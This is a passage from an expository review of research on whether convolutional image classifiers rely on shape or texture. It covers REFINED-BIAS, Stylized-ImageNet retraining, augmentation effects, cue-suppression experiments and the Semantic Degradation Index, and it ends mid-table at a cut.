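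People would probably still favour shape in a fairer test, given how well they recognise silhouettes and drawings. But the gap between 96% and 22% can't be attributed to strategy alone, because people and networks got different evidence from the pictures.

### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues designed REFINED-BIAS to deal with these problems together. It shows each cue alone instead of combining two in one picture. The shape pictures cover ten ImageNet categories with distinctive shapes, such as clock, hourglass and iPod, and the texture pictures cover ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberry, cheetah, honeycomb and brain coral. Each category has 300 pictures, ten from ImageNet and the rest from the web, for a total of 6,000.

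To make a shape picture, software separates the object from its background, blurs the inside to suppress the texture, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. This keeps the outline and inner details such as the hands of a clock. To make a texture picture, software cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranges them. The researchers then removed faulty pictures by hand, but their main findings stayed the same when they skipped this step.

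People find the new pictures much easier. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between people that is 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.

| Pictures | Cue | People's accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| style transfer | shape | 78% | 0.73 |
| style transfer | texture | 42% | 0.29 |
| REFINED-BIAS | shape | 99% | 0.98 |
| REFINED-BIAS | texture | 87% | 0.80 |

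The scoring is new as well. For each picture, the network ranks all 1,000 ImageNet labels, and the score is one divided by the rank of the correct label. Sensitivity to a cue is the average over the N pictures that show it:

sensitivity = [1/r(1) + 1/r(2) + … + 1/r(N)] / N

Here r(i) is the rank of the correct label for picture i. Suppose the correct labels for four shape pictures rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 100th. The sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.01)/4 = 0.44. Ordinary accuracy would be 25%, because it counts 2nd place and 100th place as equally wrong. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities.

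This ratio has the same flaw as the old one, since sensitivities of 0.08 and 0.02 would give the same preference as 0.8 and 0.2. The improvement comes from reporting the two sensitivities separately.

Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on the new test, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures. The sensitivities they list for the network, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50 instead, but with either value the network has no clear preference between shape and texture.

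The BagNets are a useful check because they can't combine distant parts of an image. BagNet-9 has a shape sensitivity of only 0.05 and a texture sensitivity of 0.72. Shape sensitivity rises to 0.24 in BagNet-33, as one would expect if larger patches contain more local shape. Across the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, those with larger receptive fields tended to have higher shape sensitivity and lower texture sensitivity.

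### Comparing training methods

Their main check was whether the test detects the effects that different training methods ought to have. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with 31 networks of the same architecture, each with one addition to its training. In the table, "conflicting textures" means training on pictures whose texture doesn't fit the label. Contrastive learning teaches a network to represent altered copies of a picture similarly. Mixed images are blends of two pictures, or pictures with regions masked. Adversarial training uses tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors. The third and fourth columns give statistically significant shifts in preference, and the last two give results on the new test.

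| Addition to training | Expected shift | Old test | New test | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | – | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| conflicting textures | to shape | none | to shape | 0.68–0.73 | 0.51–0.55 |
| contrastive learning | to shape | none | to shape | 0.59–0.67 | 0.43–0.53 |
| distorted textures | to shape | to shape | to shape | 0.62–0.80 | 0.52–0.60 |
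| mixed images | to shape | to texture | to shape | 0.75–0.85 | 0.60–0.74 |
| adversarial training | neither | to shape | none | 0.43–0.66 | 0.50–0.55 |

The new test matches the expectations in all five rows, and the old one in only one. The separate sensitivities are the most informative part. Mixed images made networks better at recognising both cues, which can't be seen from a single ratio. With contrastive learning, much of the shift to shape came from lower sensitivity to texture. SimCLR v2, for example, gained 0.02 in shape sensitivity but lost 0.14 in texture sensitivity.

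The comparison is weaker evidence that the new test is correct, because the researchers chose the expectations themselves. The expectation for adversarial training seems especially doubtful, because training a network to ignore tiny changes in pixels might well make it pay less attention to fine surface detail. Adversarially trained networks reached a shape bias score of about 0.74 on the old pictures, and it isn't clear that this is a mistake. The old test also had little chance of a significant result for networks trained on conflicting textures, because there were only three of them. All three scored higher for shape than the ordinary ResNet-50.

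Kim and colleagues ran the same comparison on Tartaglini and colleagues' pictures and found no significant shift for any of the five methods. Those pictures may not be sensitive enough to show a shift, or the methods may change preferences less than people expect.

The new test also gives a more consistent relation between preference and accuracy on ImageNet. On the old images, more accurate networks favoured texture when only the training method varied, and shape when only the architecture varied. On the new images, they favoured shape in both cases. When only the training method varied, accuracy rose with both sensitivity to shape and sensitivity to texture. These correlations don't show that a preference for shape makes a network more accurate.

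The old and new tests also gave different results for quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. As Kim and colleagues reduced ResNets from 32 bits to 2, accuracy fell. The old test showed a growing preference for shape, while the new test showed falling sensitivity to both shape and texture. It seems more plausible that quantisation made the networks worse at recognising everything than that it made them favour shape.

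### Whether it still measures a conflict

No picture in REFINED-BIAS contains two conflicting cues. Kim and colleagues maintain that it still measures preference, and does so more precisely, because a network's failure to recognise a cue can't be mistaken for a preference against it. That is an advantage, but how well a network recognises each cue alone doesn't determine which one it will use when both are present.

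The invented classifier from the start shows why. It gives three points for a matching surface and two for a matching outline. Tabby cats and grey foxes share the same fur, and every animal has its own outline. Given only a tabby's outline, the classifier ranks tabby first, so its shape sensitivity is 1. Given only the fur, it scores tabby and fox equally, so the correct label ranks first half the time and second the other half, and its texture sensitivity is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Its texture preference is therefore 0.75/(1 + 0.75) = 0.43. REFINED-BIAS would rate it as leaning towards shape, even though it follows the surface in every picture where surface and outline disagree.

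The ratio also depends on the choice of categories. The shape pictures and texture pictures show different categories, so the ratio compares, for example, how well a network recognises hourglasses by their contours with how well it recognises strawberries by their surface. Replacing strawberries with a category whose texture is harder to recognise would lower the measured texture preference without any change to the network. A ratio of 0.5 therefore does not necessarily mean that a network has no preference, although differences between networks tested on the same pictures can still be informative.

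Kim and colleagues also repeated the comparison of training methods with categories in which neither cue is distinctive. None of the four methods expected to favour shape now had a significant effect, but adversarial training did. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive categories. A less favourable reading is that the original results hold for the categories they picked but may not hold for the many ImageNet classes with no single distinctive cue.

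Domain shift also remains a problem, because the white contours on black look much like the edge drawings that Geirhos and colleagues had found unsuitable. Networks do far better on the new pictures, with an average accuracy of 46% for shape and 63% for texture over all 1,000 labels, but some of the difference between networks may reflect how well they handle line drawings.

REFINED-BIAS is therefore better understood as a test of how well a network can use each cue by itself. Pictures in which the cues actually conflict are still needed to test which one dominates a decision. Jiang and colleagues still regard such pictures as direct evidence of this, but accept that the estimate depends on how recognisable and well balanced the cues are. Neither test measures how much accuracy on ordinary photographs depends on each cue, which is why Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time.

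## Retraining networks to rely less on texture

A network's preference for texture could come from its architecture or from the images it was trained on. To separate the two, researchers keep the architecture and change the training. Most of the evidence points to the training images. Researchers have also used the retrained networks to test whether relying on shape makes a network more robust to noise, blur and other image damage, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

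### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues made a version of ImageNet in which each photograph keeps its layout but takes on the texture of a painting. They picked each painting at random from a collection of 79,434, so the new texture doesn't help identify the class.

They used a faster kind of style transfer than the one behind the conflicting pictures. It takes the photograph's activation maps in a trained CNN and gives each map the mean and standard deviation that it has for the painting:

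new value = s(painting) × [x − m(photo)] / s(photo) + m(painting)

Here x is the value at one position, m is the map's mean and s is its standard deviation. Suppose a map contains the values 1 and 3 for the photograph, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. If the same map has mean 10 and standard deviation 4 for the painting, the new values are 6 and 14. The larger value stays in the same position, which preserves the photograph's layout. A second network turns the adjusted maps back into a picture.

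Retraining on these pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias score from 22% to 81%. The conflicting test pictures also look painted, so familiarity with that style may have helped. But the retrained network also chose shape more often than the ordinary one on silhouettes filled with a conflicting texture, which were made without style transfer.

The table gives top-five accuracy. The first word in each heading is the training set and the second is the test set.

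| Network | Photos → photos | Photos → stylised | Stylised → stylised | Stylised → photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 mostly fails on stylised pictures, while the retrained one does well on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues take this as a sign that shape-based features transfer well. But the comparison is somewhat unfair because the retrained networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet photographs.

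BagNet-9 reaches only 10.0% accuracy on stylised pictures even after training on them, compared with 70.0% on photographs, so its tiny patches are not enough to recognise most stylised pictures. BagNet-33 still reaches 48.9% with patches that cover about 2% of the picture. Local shape therefore probably remains useful, and success on stylised pictures doesn't prove that a network uses the whole outline.

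### What the retrained networks gained

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on photographs and stylised pictures together, then trained a copy of it further on photographs alone. They tested all the networks on ImageNet, on detecting objects in Pascal VOC 2007, and on ImageNet-C, whose images are corrupted in 15 ways, including noise, blur and fog. Better networks have a higher detection score and a lower corruption error, which is measured relative to AlexNet's.

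| Training pictures | ImageNet top-one accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| stylised | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| both, then photographs | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the gain in detection to shape, since the box around an object has to fit its outline. But the network trained only on stylised pictures did not gain, as it should have if shape were the main reason.

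The results on ImageNet-C, a test set of corrupted images, have the same pattern. Training only on stylised pictures reduced the error for ten kinds of corruption, including all three kinds of noise, but raised it for the other five. The error for changes in brightness rose from 56.6 to 79.0. In a separate set of tests, the same network beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on almost every distortion except blur. The overall improvement on ImageNet-C required training on ordinary photographs as well.

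### Is texture easier for a CNN to learn?

Retraining shows that a ResNet-50 can learn to classify images by shape, but texture might still be easier for it to learn. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images labelled for both shape and texture. They trained each network once to name the shape and once to name the texture, using from 5% to 100% of the training images.

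Their fairest test used large letters built from small copies of another letter. A large H made of small S's has the shape H and the texture S, and the best possible error rate is the same for identifying either letter. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with fewer pictures and less training. BagNet-17 learned the small letters better, as expected, because it uses only small patches of the image. An architecture can therefore force a network to rely on texture, but the two ordinary CNNs have no such restriction. Because letters are very different from photographs, these results don't show whether fur is easier to learn than a cat's outline.

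Changing the architecture made fairly little difference on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 with local attention in place of convolution had a shape bias score of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%. Among 16 accurate architectures trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones tended to score higher, but all still followed texture more often than shape.

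The training objective also had some effect. SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning that needs no labels, scored 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But when Hermann and colleagues trained with labels on pictures altered in the same way as SimCLR's, the score was 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's advantage.

### Cropping, colour, blur and noise

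ImageNet training usually uses a random crop of each picture, covering 8% to 100% of its area. A small crop may contain a cat's flank and none of its outline. Hermann and colleagues found that random crops strengthen the network's bias towards texture, while centre crops weaken it.

| Network | Score, random crops | Score, centre crops | Accuracy, random crops | Accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
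| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Centre crops lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 points, and every network was still biased towards texture. Hermann and colleagues then added several changes to ResNet-50's training. Each row below includes the changes above it. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes.

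| Training | Shape bias score | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
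| + more pictures altered | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The final network follows shape more often than texture, even though no step uses style transfer. The number of answers that match the shape more than triples, so the score isn't rising just because the network has become worse at recognising textures. The result also fits Wolff and Wolff's finding that a network follows a cue less often when the cue varies more during training.

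Accuracy on sketches helps in interpreting the score. Most of the improvement on sketches came with colour distortion, which did not reduce accuracy on photographs. From the third row to the last, the score doubles but accuracy on sketches rises by only 1.5 points.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) altered the training pictures in an order based on human development. Early in training, the network saw blurred pictures with weak colour and no low-contrast detail, and the pictures gradually became normal. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, ResNet-50's shape-bias score rose from 34% to between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. The version that scored 70% was also two points more accurate than the ordinary network, so a higher score needn't reduce accuracy. Raising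 the score without losing accuracy may be easier on ecoset, because its categories don't separate breeds of dog.

Contrast had the largest effect. Developing contrast sensitivity alone gave a score of 73%, while blur alone gave 41%. Lu and colleagues suggest that high-contrast parts of a picture mostly carry the structure of objects, and low-contrast parts mostly carry texture.

They also tested networks on scenes arranged to form a larger abstract shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of pictures, one trained on stylised pictures in 14.3%, and their own most shape-biased network in 36.2%. A network can therefore get a high shape bias score and still be poor at recognising a shape formed by separate parts.

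### Changing the preference without retraining the filters

Hermann and colleagues found that simple classifiers could recover shape from the last convolutional layers of networks that classified images mostly by texture. In AlexNet, shape became harder to recover through the fully connected layers, while texture became easier. In ResNet-50, shape became harder to recover after the step that averages each feature map over all positions. Some of the information about shape is therefore lost close to the output, which helps to explain why these networks classified mostly by texture.

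Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, found that a small adjustment can make a network rely more on shape. They trained a ResNet-18 on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and froze its filters. They then trained it further on stylised pictures, changing only two numbers per activation map, one that multiplies the map and one added to it. This strengthens or weakens maps without changing what the filters detect. Shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400 pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. The filters had evidently captured a good deal about shape already, but the network made little use of it.

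Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, tried to make a network rely more on shape without changing any weights before the last layer. They spread out the max-pooling window so that it skips every second position. A 3×3 window still compares nine values but now spans a 5×5 area, which widens the receptive field. They did this in a ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, and trained only its final layer on six small datasets. They compared it with a network whose convolutional filters had been spread out before it was trained on ImageNet.

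The second column of the table gives their measure of how much a dataset depends on shape. It is the similarity between the original pictures and copies that software has smoothed to remove fine texture while keeping strong edges. A value of 1 means the two are identical.

| Dataset | Similarity after smoothing | Ordinary network | Pooling spread out | Filters spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
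| silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

The change in pooling improves accuracy only on silhouettes and traffic signs. The gains are small, with about 7 more of 1,400 silhouettes and 16 more of 953 signs classified correctly. Sawada and colleagues recommend the method for datasets that score above 0.8, but accuracy fell on two of the four datasets above that score. The measure predicts the results of spreading out the filters much better than it predicts the results of changing the pooling.

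They infer a shift towards shape from these accuracies and report no results on conflicting pictures. Accuracy on dogs may instead have fallen because the later filters now receive maps unlike those they were trained on. This mismatch could do the most harm where the original network was best prepared, and that network had already trained on ImageNet, the source of the dog pictures.

### Does following shape make a network robust?

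Geirhos and colleagues argue that a network that follows shape should cope better with noise, rain and snow, which easily disturb texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. Mummadi and colleagues object that training on stylised pictures makes texture useless but also exposes the network to much more varied pictures, and that this variety alone might improve robustness.

To separate the two effects, the experiment used several versions of a 20-class training set. Some contained edge maps, which are white contours on black with no texture. Others contained edge maps rendered in the style of a painting, or an equal blend of these and the original photographs. Each network trained first on its own version and then on that version together with photographs. All of them were about 87% accurate on undamaged photographs. The shape and texture columns show the number of answers of each type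 on 100 pictures whose shape and texture conflict, and the last column shows average accuracy over the 15 kinds of damage.

| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
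| stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps gave more shape answers than the one trained on stylised photographs, but was 16 points less accurate on damaged pictures. The most robust network gave fewer shape answers than any other except the ordinary one. Mummadi and colleagues found much the same with ResNet-50. Training on edge maps led to more shape answers than training on stylised photographs (164 against 141 out of 400), but far lower accuracy on damaged pictures (52.2% against 78.2%). Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

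They conclude that the variety of styles causes the robustness and that the preference for shape is mostly a by-product. The experiment shows that a stronger preference for shape isn't enough to make a network robust. It is weaker evidence that shape never helps, because a network trained on clean contours may depend on sharp edges, which noise and blur can damage.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. They tested them all on the same computers with the same image processing, since small differences in either can change the results. Five of the networks show how loosely shape bias score and robustness are connected. Here the last column is plain accuracy on ImageNet-C, so higher is better.

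| Training | Shape bias score | ImageNet | Damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% |
| stylised pictures only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| a modern training recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| strong random alterations (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% |
| strongest adversarial training | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% |

The modern recipe improved robustness but slightly lowered the score. Burgert and colleagues later tested this kind of recipe by weakening one cue at a time. Of the networks Geirhos and colleagues trained, the one trained on both photographs and stylised pictures had the lowest corruption error but scored only about a third.

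Among networks without adversarial training, a higher score correlated with better results only on pictures such as sketches, cartoons and paintings, and only moderately. This makes sense because such pictures lack the usual textures. Adversarially trained networks resisted adversarial attacks best when their score was near 50%. Gavrikov and Keuper caution that these networks shared almost all their settings, so something other than the balance of cues may explain the pattern.

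Across all 48 networks, those with higher scores tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. This may be partly because the score was measured on pictures with conflicting cues, since Kim and colleagues found with REFINED-BIAS that accuracy rose with sensitivity to both cues.

Averages also hide differences between kinds of damage. In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) trained two ResNet-50s on 64 classes of animals and 64 of man-made objects. They replaced about half of one network's training pictures with edge maps or similar images that suppress texture, and about half of the other's with pictures cut into squares that were then shuffled. On damaged pictures, the shape-trained network averaged 45.6% accuracy against the texture-trained network's 41.3%, and it led by 9 points on Gaussian noise. The texture-trained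 network did better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which bends the picture. Its lead was negligible for one kind of blur but nearly 7 points for another. Blurring and bending alter an outline, so texture may be the more stable cue there.

The most useful cue also depends on the class of object. Qiu and colleagues trained some networks only on texture images and others only on shape images. The texture-trained networks were more accurate on animals (74% against 69%), while the shape-trained networks were more accurate on man-made objects (71% against 62%). Networks trained on ordinary photographs also had a stronger texture bias for animals than for man-made objects. This supports a suggestion by Hermann and colleagues that ImageNet's many dog breeds make networks rely more on texture.

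## Weakening one cue at a time

A suppression experiment weakens one cue in ordinary photographs, leaves the others as intact as possible, and measures how much accuracy a network keeps. The greyscale tests described earlier do this with colour. Doing the same with texture and shape avoids the need to make and score pictures with conflicting cues. But showing that a network relies more on one cue than the other requires weakening both by the same amount, and there is no agreed unit for measuring how much each has been weakened.

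### A forerunner from 2021

Dai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models*, compared four cues in four kinds of CNN trained on ImageNet. They altered pictures from 100 randomly chosen classes. To remove colour, they replaced the three channels with their average. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but spares strong edges. To weaken edges, they located the contours with software and blurred them. To destroy what they call topology, they cut the picture into pieces and shuffled them. Their measure is the feature contribution rate:

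FCR = 1 − (original accuracy − altered accuracy) / original accuracy

This simplifies to altered accuracy divided by original accuracy, which is the fraction of accuracy retained. Despite the name, a low rate means the cue matters a lot.

Texture and topology mattered more than colour and edges, and the most important cue varied from class to class. To find out why, Dai and colleagues trained small networks to tell four animals apart, keeping one animal the same and changing the other three. Smoothing a pig's hair did more harm when the other animals were hippopotamuses, walruses and sea lions than when they were cats, dogs and lions, which are hairy too. Weakening a fox's shape did more harm among rabbits, horses and bears than among huskies, wolves and golden retrievers. So how much a network relies on a cue to recognise an animal depends partly on the other animals in the task.

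The experiments also showed that a stronger intervention, such as heavier edge blurring, doesn't necessarily leave less of the cue. In a test with lions, light blurring lowered accuracy, but beyond a certain point more blurring raised it again. Dai and colleagues explain that a heavily blurred outline creates new edges.

### Twenty people and twelve networks

Burgert and colleagues tested people as well as networks. They collected 50 ImageNet images for each of 16 everyday categories, 800 in all, and made four altered copies of each photograph.

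| Cue weakened | Intervention |
|---|---|
| global shape | cut into 3×3 pieces, each about 75 pixels wide, and shuffle |
| local shape | cut into 6×6 pieces, each about 37 pixels wide, and shuffle |
| texture | bilateral filter |
| colour | greyscale |

A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving little weight to those of a very different colour. In a photo of a dark cat against a bright sky, it blends the hairs of the coat together but mostly preserves the border between the cat and the sky.

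Twenty people saw each photograph once, in one of its five versions, so four people judged each version. The pictures appeared as briefly as in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, but people chose from 16 written category names or "not clear" instead of silhouette icons. For each network, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet labels in each category and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total exceeded 0.5.

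The table gives retained accuracy for people and eight of the twelve networks.

| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
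| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 keeps about 80% of its accuracy when a filter smooths the texture, but only 28% when the image is cut into small pieces and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and aren't inherently biased towards texture. People also lose the most accuracy when small pieces are shuffled, but they lose far less than the basic ResNet-50 does. CLIP's results are the closest to theirs.

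The 0.5 threshold makes the networks look somewhat worse than they are, because shuffling can lower a network's confidence without changing its first choice. When Burgert and colleagues took the highest-scoring category instead, the figure for fine shuffling rose from 28% to 36% for the basic ResNet-50 and from 65% to 75%, about the human level, for ConvNeXtV2. The order of the cues stayed the same.

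"Local shape" is an imprecise name for what fine shuffling destroys, because the 37-pixel pieces are slightly wider than BagNet-33's patches and still contain some local shape. The basic ResNet-50 performs fairly well with 75-pixel pieces and badly with 37-pixel ones, so it seems to depend on structures that fit in the larger pieces but not the smaller ones. This agrees with Farahat and colleagues' conclusion that CNNs combine small features into medium-sized ones. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that an ordinary CNN needs little more than texture, since each shuffled piece keeps its texture.

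### All 1,000 classes, and two cues at once

A test with 16 broad categories is easy, so Burgert and colleagues repeated it on all of ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Averaged over the classes, the network kept 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after fine shuffling. Shuffling reduced accuracy more than smoothing did in 88% of the classes. But smoothing reduced accuracy about twice as much as it did with 16 categories, probably because the network had to separate many similar classes, including breeds of dog.

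The exceptions mostly make sense. Corn, zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls were unusually robust to shuffling, and Chesapeake Bay retrievers, stingrays and bath towels were unusually sensitive to smoothing. The classes most sensitive to greyscale are more puzzling, because they include ladles, coffeepots and sunglasses, which have no obvious characteristic colour.

When cues overlap, retained accuracy can fail to show that a network uses them. If a network can recognise a cat equally well by its fur or its ears, weakening either one barely lowers accuracy. Burgert and colleagues therefore also weakened two cues at a time, using networks pretrained on ImageNet and several collections of everyday photographs. Accuracy was highest when only shape was left intact, lower when only texture was, and close to zero when only colour was.

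The single-cue result for colour is fairly reliable. Greyscale removes all the colour information, whereas the filter removes only part of the texture, yet greyscale reduces accuracy the least in every network in the table, so a weak intervention can't explain its smaller effect. On everyday categories, networks seem able to compensate for missing colour more easily than for the other cues, although the results for flowers and birds show that this doesn't hold for every task.

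### How strong the interventions were

The comparison between shape and texture is much less reliable, as the researchers' own measurements show. Their texture score is based on the variation of brightness within small windows and the share of fine detail in the picture. Their shape score measures how well the edges and gradients of the altered picture line up with those of the original. An unaltered picture scores 1 on both.

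| Intervention | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| bilateral filter | 0.521 | 0.796 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.349 | 0.662 |
| box blur | 0.193 | 0.363 |
| 6×6 pieces, shuffled | 1.000 | 0.176 |
| 6×6 pieces, rotated in place | 1.000 | 0.293 |

The filter leaves more than half of the texture score, while shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape score, so a network that relied equally on both cues could easily lose more accuracy to shuffling. Burgert and colleagues had a good reason to choose a gentle filter, because stronger smoothing also ruins shape. Box blur, for example, removes far more texture but leaves a shape score of only 0.363.

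We also can't correct for the difference by comparing 0.521 with 0.176, because the texture score ignores where the detail is, while the shape score depends on exact positions. When Jiang and colleagues moved a photograph sideways by five pixels, a change that doesn't matter for recognising it, its shape score dropped sharply. The two scores confirm that each intervention affects the cue it targets, but they don't measure how strongly.

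Comparisons between networks avoid this problem, since every network was tested on the same altered pictures. ConvNeXt handles fine shuffling better than the basic ResNet-50, but this may be because such pictures are more like those it was trained on. Modern training often includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. According to the training settings that Burgert and colleagues compiled, eight of their twelve networks were trained with CutMix, and these retained 44% to 76% of their accuracy under fine shuffling. The other four retained 22% to 42%. This pattern is only suggestive, because the networks differ in many other ways, but Burgert and colleagues also warn that training alterations resembling the test may have affected the results.

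A small loss under shuffling doesn't mean that a network cannot use arrangement, either. In the picture pairs of Doshi and colleagues, the same 16 pieces form two different objects. Transformers trained on images paired with text were among the best performers on these pairs. CLIP, which was also trained that way, loses the least to shuffling of the twelve networks. A network that can use several kinds of evidence may rely on another kind when one disappears.

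### Damage from the cuts

Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of the false edges between shuffled pieces by copying only the two-pixel-wide seams of a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original. The table shows retained accuracy.

| Network | Pieces | Seams only | Full shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 4×4 | 80.9% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 8×8 | 54.0% | 6.9% |
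| ResNet-50, modern training | 4×4 | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 8×8 | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4×4 | 95.7% | 85.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8×8 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Full shuffling always does more harm than the seams alone, so the seams explain only part of the damage, though a large part for the ResNets. With 8×8 pieces, the modern ResNet-50 loses about 45 points from the seams alone and 66 from full shuffling, while ConvNeXtV2 loses only 9 from the seams and 65 from full shuffling. The seams also interrupt some real contours, so not all of the damage they do comes from false edges. Even so, the 28% for the basic ResNet-50 probably overstates its reliance on local shape.

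### Do preference and reliance change together?

If training makes a network follow shape more often, it might also lose more accuracy when shape is weakened. Kihara and colleagues found this in a ResNet-34 trained to match the outputs of a network that had learned from an event camera, which records changes in brightness and so captures mostly edges. The ResNet-34 followed shape more often than an ordinary one on pictures with conflicting cues. Its accuracy also fell faster as pictures were cut into smaller pieces and shuffled. Kihara and colleagues still describe their result as a shift in preference and treat the two tests as complementary.

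Kim and colleagues found less agreement when they applied the suppression method to their collection of ResNet-50s. Networks trained on conflicting textures appeared to shift towards texture, although Kim and colleagues had expected the opposite. Contrastive learning and training on distorted textures produced no significant shift. These results are a reason for caution about the method, but they don't refute it, because the study reduced the losses to a single preference and compared that preference with expectations about which cue a network prefers.

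### The Semantic Degradation Index

In July 2026 Jiang and colleagues proposed the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), a common scale for comparing interventions by how much harder each makes it to tell the categories apart.

The index represents each picture as a list of numbers, z, which we can think of as a point in space. Let m(k) be the average position of the n(k) pictures in category k, and m the average position of all pictures. The distance of a picture from the overall average has two parts:

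z − m = [z − m(k)] + [m(k) − m]

If we square both sides and add up over all pictures, the products of the two parts cancel, because deviations from a category's own average add up to zero. The total scatter therefore splits into a within-class and a between-class part:

S(within) = the sum over all pictures of ‖z − m(k)‖²

S(between) = n(1) × ‖m(1) − m‖² + … + n(K) × ‖m(K) − m‖²

Categories are easy to separate when their averages lie far apart and their pictures lie close together, so Jiang and colleagues divide one by the other (adding a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero):

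J = S(between) / S(within)

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

An index of 0 means the categories are as separable as before, and an index of 1 means their averages coincide. Moving all the points closer together by the same factor doesn't change the index, because it shrinks both kinds of scatter equally.

As an invented example, suppose that one number describes each picture, and that we have two cats and two elephants.

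| Pictures | Cats | Elephants | S(between) | S(within) | J | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 36 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
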